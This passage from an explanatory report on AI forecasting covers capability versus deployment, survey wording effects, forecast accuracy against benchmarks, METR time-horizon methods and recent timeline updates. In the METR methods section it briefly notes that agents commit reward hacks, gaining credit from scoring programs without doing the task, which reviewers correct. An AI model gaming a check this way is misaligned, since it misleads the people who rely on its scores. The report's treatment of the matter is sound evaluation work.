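# Forecasting AI progress when expectations and actual capability diverge

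## What exactly does a forecast of AI progress predict?

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will be able to do particular things, and what will change once they can. Forecasters include AI researchers answering surveys, bettors on prediction markets, economists, company executives and a few full-time specialists. Some extend a trend in test scores. Others project how much computing power developers will have and estimate what AI systems could do with it, or average the dates that many informed people give. Officials, investors and AI companies base plans on these forecasts.

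Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. Much of the difference comes from real disagreement about the technology, but some arises because forecasters use the same words for different events. "AI will be able to do X by 2030" might mean that a system has done X once in a laboratory, that it does X reliably, that businesses use it for X, or that this use has begun to affect national statistics.

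### Four quantities

*Capability* is what an AI system can do under test conditions, at least some of the time. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds at a given task under real conditions. *Deployment* means putting a system into regular use for real work, rather than a demonstration or pilot. *Economic effect* is the resulting change in output, prices, wages or employment.

Capability can jump while reliability stays low, because a single success is enough to establish a capability. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that the steps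 are valid. The theorem is true no matter how many attempts failed before the proof succeeded. A payroll department, however, has no program that certifies every answer, and somebody goes unpaid when an answer is wrong.

Reliability also varies widely between tasks that look alike. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human help. The agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model.

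A reliable system may go unused because of the law, the cost, or the difficulty of connecting it to a firm's records. Firms can also deploy a system before it is reliable, where users can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Wide use may change the economy little, at least until firms reorganise their work around the tool. An employer who expects AI to take over a job may even stop hiring for it before any system can do it.

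*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in three stages. (Language models drafted most of this study for the research organisation RAND, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it.) *Capability existence* is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows include the ability. *Societal transformation onset* is when the ability begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. The scheme has no separate stage for reliability, which belongs somewhere between existence and deployment, where many disappointments happen.

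Sarma and colleagues at RAND use artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their main example, defining it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They say most forecasting methods are designed to predict capability, so a minister who looks up an AGI date to learn about jobs has probably found a forecast of capability instead. It is less clear how long economic effects take to follow capability. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues do not assume that the old gaps will hold for AI, and that caution seems right.

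### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most evidence about capability comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. If a system answers 160 of 200 tax questions correctly, it scores 80% and beats a rival that scores 70%. The score alone doesn't show how hard the questions were or what work a system scoring 80% could do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised a more intuitive unit. The *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. Picking out which of four files is a shell script took three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took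 nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. The researchers then had AI agents try each task about eight times and fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The 50% time horizon is h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Suppose an agent nearly always completes five-minute tasks, completes about half of two-hour tasks, and almost never completes two-day tasks. Its 50% horizon is about two hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is several times shorter.

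OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

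A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. On tasks it completes, an agent is typically several times faster than a person. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

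A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR times skilled people who come to the task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code on a small set of real issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take well under half an hour for somebody who knows the project.

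Equal steps along the scale are not equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This matters for forecasts that extend a straight line through past doublings.

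The scale also covers only work that a program can mark. METR's November 2026 update added some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the models produced no useful evaluations of AI, in the view of METR's staff, when asked to design new ones, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

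### Forecasts, targets, promises and hype

A *forecast* is what someone believes will happen, ideally with a probability. A *target* is what they aim for, and a *promise* is what they tell others to expect. The same executive may think a product has an even chance of working by December, set a target of June because engineers need a deadline, and promise it to customers by September.

*Hype* means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available when they are made. Whether a claim counts as hype therefore doesn't depend on whether it later comes true.

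A current example of a target is OpenAI's goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That month, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached this goal, and that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition describes a capability but includes no success rate, so a system could meet it and still finish fewer than half of much shorter tasks unaided.

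### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known example of how wording affects AI forecasts, from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about "full automation of labour", the point when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

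This seems to make little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to automate.

The questions that produced the 2047 and 2116 dates carried the same instruction: "Think feasibility, not adoption." This wording conflicts with the summary by Sarma and colleagues, who treat 2047 as a date for capability and 2116 as a date for deployment, and describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues list respondents ignoring the instruction among the possible causes of the gap, but they call the gap surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it.

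The paper offers other possible explanations for the different answers to the two questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of obstacles to automation. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

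Another wording effect in the same survey is large enough to make these explanations easier to believe. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give machine intelligence a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. If asking the question differently can double the forecast time, then replacing "tasks" with "occupations" could plausibly add decades. The gap between tasks and occupations also appears in other surveys. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which covers a survey of 352 researchers, put full automation 122 years away, again far later than machines that surpass people at all tasks.

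So the 69 years are not an estimate of how long AI takes to spread through the economy. Respondents may have allowed for such a delay, but nobody has measured how much of the 69 years it accounts for.

### "AI will do the work of an accountant by 2028"

Take this sentence as a forecast, and suppose that 2028 has come and gone. All the numbers here are invented.

A research group built a benchmark of 300 accounting problems, each with the necessary documents attached and one correct answer. The best AI system scores 94% and qualified accountants average 88%, so the forecaster claims that the prediction has come true.

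Meanwhile, an accounting firm lets the same system close the monthly books of 100 clients with nobody checking. Each set of books takes 40 steps, and the system gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and none are caught, the chance of a set with no mistakes is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. About 55 clients get books with a mistake, and the firm ends the trial. The system would probably do worse on real books, where an invoice may be missing and someone has to call the supplier. METR gives similar reasons why even an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score.

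A few other, less ambitious firms use the system for their simplest clients, have an accountant review its work, and find that they need a fifth fewer accountants. At those firms, the forecast looks true or nearly true.

A labour economist looking at the national figures would not notice the change. If the adopting firms employ 2% of accountants, the fall comes to 0.4% of the profession, which ordinary variation in hiring would easily hide.

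The forecaster could have avoided the argument by naming a quantity that somebody could check, as in "There is a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 at least one in ten large accounting firms will close some clients' monthly books without human review."

### Errors in both directions

Expectations can run ahead of capability or fall behind it. In the 2023 survey, they fell behind. Respondents put the 50% date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved three years later. Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof, so it might not count as AI solving the problem under a strict reading, and a 50% date always leaves some chance of an earlier result. People close to the field also underestimate progress over much shorter periods. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR,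 published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, she wrote that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative.

Expecting too much of AI and expecting too little cause different harms. A firm that expects too much may dismiss its bookkeepers, discover the 55 faulty sets of books, and then refuse to use the tool even for the simple clients it could have handled. This is expensive, but the firm discovers its mistake quickly and can hire again. A government that expects too little of a system able to help with cyberattacks may have no safeguards ready when the system arrives, and a dangerous capability can do harm long before it is widely used. Sarma and colleagues would therefore tie safety and security measures to capability, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic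 change, which leaves more time to adjust.

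## Have forecasts of AI been too optimistic or too cautious?

Forecasters have been both too optimistic and too cautious. For decades, people expected human-level AI within about 20 years, and it did not arrive. Since early 2025, forecasters have more often expected too little, at least for test scores and revenue. But people who predicted that jobs and national output would hardly change have so far been right.

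### Dates for human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, some as old as 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote, a habit that Sarma and colleagues also mention. Experts gave similar dates to non-experts, and the predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates had not yet passed. A date about 20 years away is soon enough to interest readers, but few people will come back to check it.

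Surveys of researchers produced later dates. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that the experts they surveyed in 2012 and 2013 typically gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a date of 2060, almost the same as the 2058 given in a survey three years earlier. Researchers who had answered in 2016 were also surveyed again, and they moved their date from 2062 to 2076, shortly before progress sped up. By the 2023 survey, the date had moved up to 2047.

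Nobody can score these answers yet because the forecast dates are still in the future. Forecasts that look a year or two ahead can be scored, and most of them are about benchmarks.

### Test scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, ran an early test of this kind, in which forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best scores on four benchmarks over the following years. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best system reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They were too optimistic about one benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist inputs meant to fool them. Forecasts made after these results, for June 2023, came much closer.

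A larger exercise gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on its 2022 tournament of 169 experts and *superforecasters*, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved a 9.3% chance on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, a reading test. Experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

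These people expected too much of green technology, so they were not timid about technology in general. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50. It cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air were at least 30 times too high.

An online survey about 2025 drew a different crowd and produced much better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior people with some background in AI. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the best scores at the end of 2025:

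| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

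OpenAI announced o3 soon after the survey opened, raising the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score to 24%, so respondents who answered after the announcement had a better starting point. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

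The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a broader survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Its record on benchmarks looks more like that of the 2022 tournament. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the experts' median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming contests, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

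The panel had better information when it forecast time horizons, but progress was still faster than it expected. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

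Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and has since scored his own forecasts. He had argued that year for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that his numbers were often too low. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, and by his figures AI reached 53% a year early. His forecast of six hours for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 looked on track in October. Three of his forecasts fell inside the ranges he had given, and the two that missed underestimated the pace of progress.

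The 94% score on FrontierMath and the forecast of 32% do not refer to quite the same test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's makers corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. But scores had passed 32% before the correction. A higher forecast was also possible in August 2025, since respondents to the online survey had already predicted that scores would reach 40% a year earlier than the date of the 32% forecast.

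Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have been too cautious, unlike those for 2025, which were too optimistic. In January, the longest 50% time horizon was just under five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in March, Cotra gave more weight to a simpler count. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once, though only four reliably. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December if anyone could measure them, so this forecast may never be scored cleanly.

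### Mathematics

Forecasts were furthest off on famous mathematical problems. In December 2024, a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers again asked when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, about 28 years earlier.

Alpöge's part in the proof may excuse the survey's respondents, but it doesn't excuse the panel, whose question covered AI either solving a Millennium problem or "substantially" assisting. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025, and the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A single event with a 10% chance proves little about the forecaster when it happens, but the panel's forecast looks worse because experts also gave low odds to the Olympiad medal and the tournament's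 MATH scores.

Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that call for new ideas. Cotra had similarly judged in January that in 2026 AI probably would not write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top mathematics or computer science venue. By October, on Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, had called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

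### Revenue, use and the wider economy

Forecasters also expected too little of AI outside benchmarks, at least on revenue. Respondents to the online survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue (a recent month's sales times twelve) at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra, who had been too optimistic about test scores, predicted about $17 billion.

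Some of this error came from the survey question, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling Epoch AI's figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

The pattern continued in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of the year. Todd found that they had already reached $100 billion in July, although a later restatement of OpenAI's revenue may change the comparison. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

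Forecasters were closer on AI use at work. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They did worse on weapons risk. Respondents to the online survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert training.

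They also overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses to increase concern.

Cautious forecasts were right about the economy as a whole. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of it "will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and as of October Todd saw none. This is compatible with the surprise about revenue, because a hundred billion dollars a year is roughly 0.3% of the American economy, and some of the money comes from customers abroad.

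It is also an easy forecast to get right, because national output rarely jumps. People who expect AGI soon and people who expect it in 2060 could both have predicted a normal 2026. The normal figures are therefore evidence against forecasts of upheaval by now, but they do little to distinguish between the remaining views.

Forecasters generally underestimated AI's test scores, its mathematical ability and the revenue of a few companies. They underestimated its use at work to a lesser extent, and did not underestimate public concern. GDP and jobs have mostly turned out as they expected.

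### How *AI 2027* has fared

One forecast from this period, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was bold enough that it could prove too optimistic. It tells a detailed story of the years to 2027, with figures for test scores, revenue and computing power. In the story, AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027, then speeds up AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

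The *AI 2027* authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. Many readers took 2027 for their central estimate. The confusion is understandable because the timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, as co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

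In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with how fast each quantity actually moved. They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes that take 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 in reality. They raised the figure to about 75% after more data arrived by July 2026, and Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% from the team's August update.

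Individual predictions differed widely from the average. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its authors also think AI was speeding up software research less than they had supposed. But revenue was higher than predicted. OpenAI's was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion. The gap was much wider by September 2026. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion by then, and Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

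Forecasters who grade their own work have some choice over the result. For example, time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the overall result from about 65% to 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. Lifland and Kokotajlo publish these alternatives and prefer the lower figure, which counts in their favour. On any of these figures, the scenario was too fast overall but still closer to events than most of the panel's benchmark forecasts.

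### Why forecasters erred

AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and much of the recent forecasting error came from doubt about whether the faster rate would last. In early 2025 nobody could tell, so Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. This was reasonable at the time, since a short run of quick gains often ends, but the faster rate continued. Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026 and moved only from just under 20 hours to 24.

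Another cause is the shape of score curves. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S, slow at the bottom, steep in the middle and slow again near the top. Suppose that a system starts at 2% and that its odds of solving a typical problem, s/(1 − s), double every four months. The score then goes

2% → 4% → 8% → 14% → 25% → 40% → 57% → 72% → 84% → 91%

with the same underlying improvement at each step. A forecaster who sees the first gain of two points and draws a straight line expects 12% after 20 months. The actual score is 40%. Todd says he made this mistake, not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

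Forecasters who know that benchmark scores follow an S-curve must still judge where the curve flattens. Some respondents to the online survey saw SWE-bench Verified at 72%, reasoned that scores climb quickly on the steep part of the curve, and forecast a score close to 90%. The score stopped at about 81%. Epoch AI finds their reasoning sound and cannot fully explain why their forecasts were too high.

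The choice of questions also affects whether forecasts look too optimistic or too cautious. People build benchmarks out of tasks that current systems fail, so scores have much more room to rise than to fall, and a cautious forecaster will nearly always guess too low. Developers also work hard to raise the scores that everyone watches. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, many of the 38 scored questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, and on those questions individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed no change. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over the whole set, although experts did clearly better on AI.

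The misses are also related. MATH, FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems all concern mathematics, where AI has advanced unusually fast, so they look more like one large surprise than four separate ones.

Forecasters who are accurate on short-range questions may not be accurate on long-range ones. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the scored questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. That result concerns risk rather than AGI dates, but it is a reason not to defer on those dates to the forecasters who best predicted last year's benchmark results.

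### The current spread of dates

Informed forecasts now differ by more than 20 years. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose members have moved their forecasts in both directions. Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts moved later during 2025, from 2031 to 2035. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

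Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

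Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal models had gained points on a combined test score about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the tests' difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. It thought growth in computing power was not enough to explain the speedup, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

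Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They have mostly concluded that the model was badly wrong, rather than that the 1.7 estimate is too high. Their simpler methods predict the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, predicts it in February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it seems.

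The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates for AGI in June 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

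The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. If we include that chance and treat the medians as one person's beliefs, which is only roughly right, the probability of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057. The experts' chance of AGI by 2039 comes to about 20%. The question also asks panelists to predict the panel's future opinion, and the organisers have misreported a similarly framed question before. Readers noticed the error after the panel's launch and the organisers corrected it, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

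The definitions do not explain the gap between the two groups and, if anything, should narrow it. The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat top experts at virtually everything decades before the panel expects it to beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks, even though the first is harder. The panel's conditions about cost and commercial release could add a few years to its forecast, and waiting for most panelists to agree could add more, but hardly 20 years in total.

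Most of the gap therefore seems to be real disagreement, and the panelists also disagree with each other. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty. Timing may explain some of the gap with the AI Futures Project, since panelists gave their dates in April and May, before METR's estimate and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

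## Why do AI systems score higher on tests than they perform at work?

Most test tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to finish them, and a program can check the result. Much real work has none of these features, so an AI system can do far better on tests than on the job, even if its score isn't exaggerated. The gap is also wider for jobs that require a higher success rate. A system that completes half of the tasks that take people three days may be reliable only on tasks that take them minutes.

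Many forecasts of unattended AI work rely on METR's time horizon, so much of the argument about the gap is about how METR calculates the time horizon and what that measure leaves out.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

By early 2026, METR's set of tasks had grown to about 230, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. The people it times generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR excludes failed attempts, and if nobody finished or tried a task, a researcher estimates its length.

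METR connects the AI model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and adjusts this setup on separate practice tasks before the main test. Reviewers look for *reward hacks*, in which an agent gets credit from the scoring program without doing the task, and correct the affected scores.

Next, METR fits its logistic curve to each model's results by finding the horizon h and slope β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Because some tasks closely resemble each other, METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

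Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The choice of tasks causes most of this uncertainty. The human completion times used to measure task length are also noisy. In March, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. People have never completed most of the longer tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of those tasks are largely estimates.

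METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's strongest contractors tended to get the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

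### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours (about three and a half working days) at a 50% success rate. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

The new rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, is much faster than the long-run trend. METR (2026) introduced an earlier set of tasks in January and estimated then that the horizon had doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, since 2019. A horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at that older rate and tenfold at the new one. The older trend pointed to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. At the new rate, a horizon of 27 hours would reach that length around September 2027.

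That date depends on the rate holding. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable curves fit the earlier measurements about equally well but give very different forecasts. It is also unclear what a one-month horizon would mean. People usually do month-long projects with colleagues and a manager, but METR's tasks involve no interaction with other people, as its January note points out. An agent with a one-month horizon might be able to work alone for that long, or it might need as much feedback as a human employee gets.

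Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement, though they are improving. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. They also rated the designs against a standard, and Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in an earlier study of whether AI progress had sped up. The three measures that showed a speed-up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically.

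### What a 27-hour horizon means at higher success rates

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so the horizon at 80% or 99% success is often more relevant than the one at 50%. A simple model gives a rough conversion. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, with time measured in human working hours. Its chance of finishing a task of length t without failing is then

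p = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Solving for t gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability p:

t = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

A 27-hour horizon at a 50% success rate shrinks to about 8.7 hours at 80%, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is about 0.32. At 99%, the factor is 0.0145, which leaves 23 minutes.

METR's logistic curve gives a different conversion, t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which depends on the slope β. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.6. The right-hand column below applies that slope to a 27-hour horizon. The newest models have their own slopes, so the column's figures are only illustrative.

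| Success rate | If failure is equally likely at each moment | On METR's curve, with the slope of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
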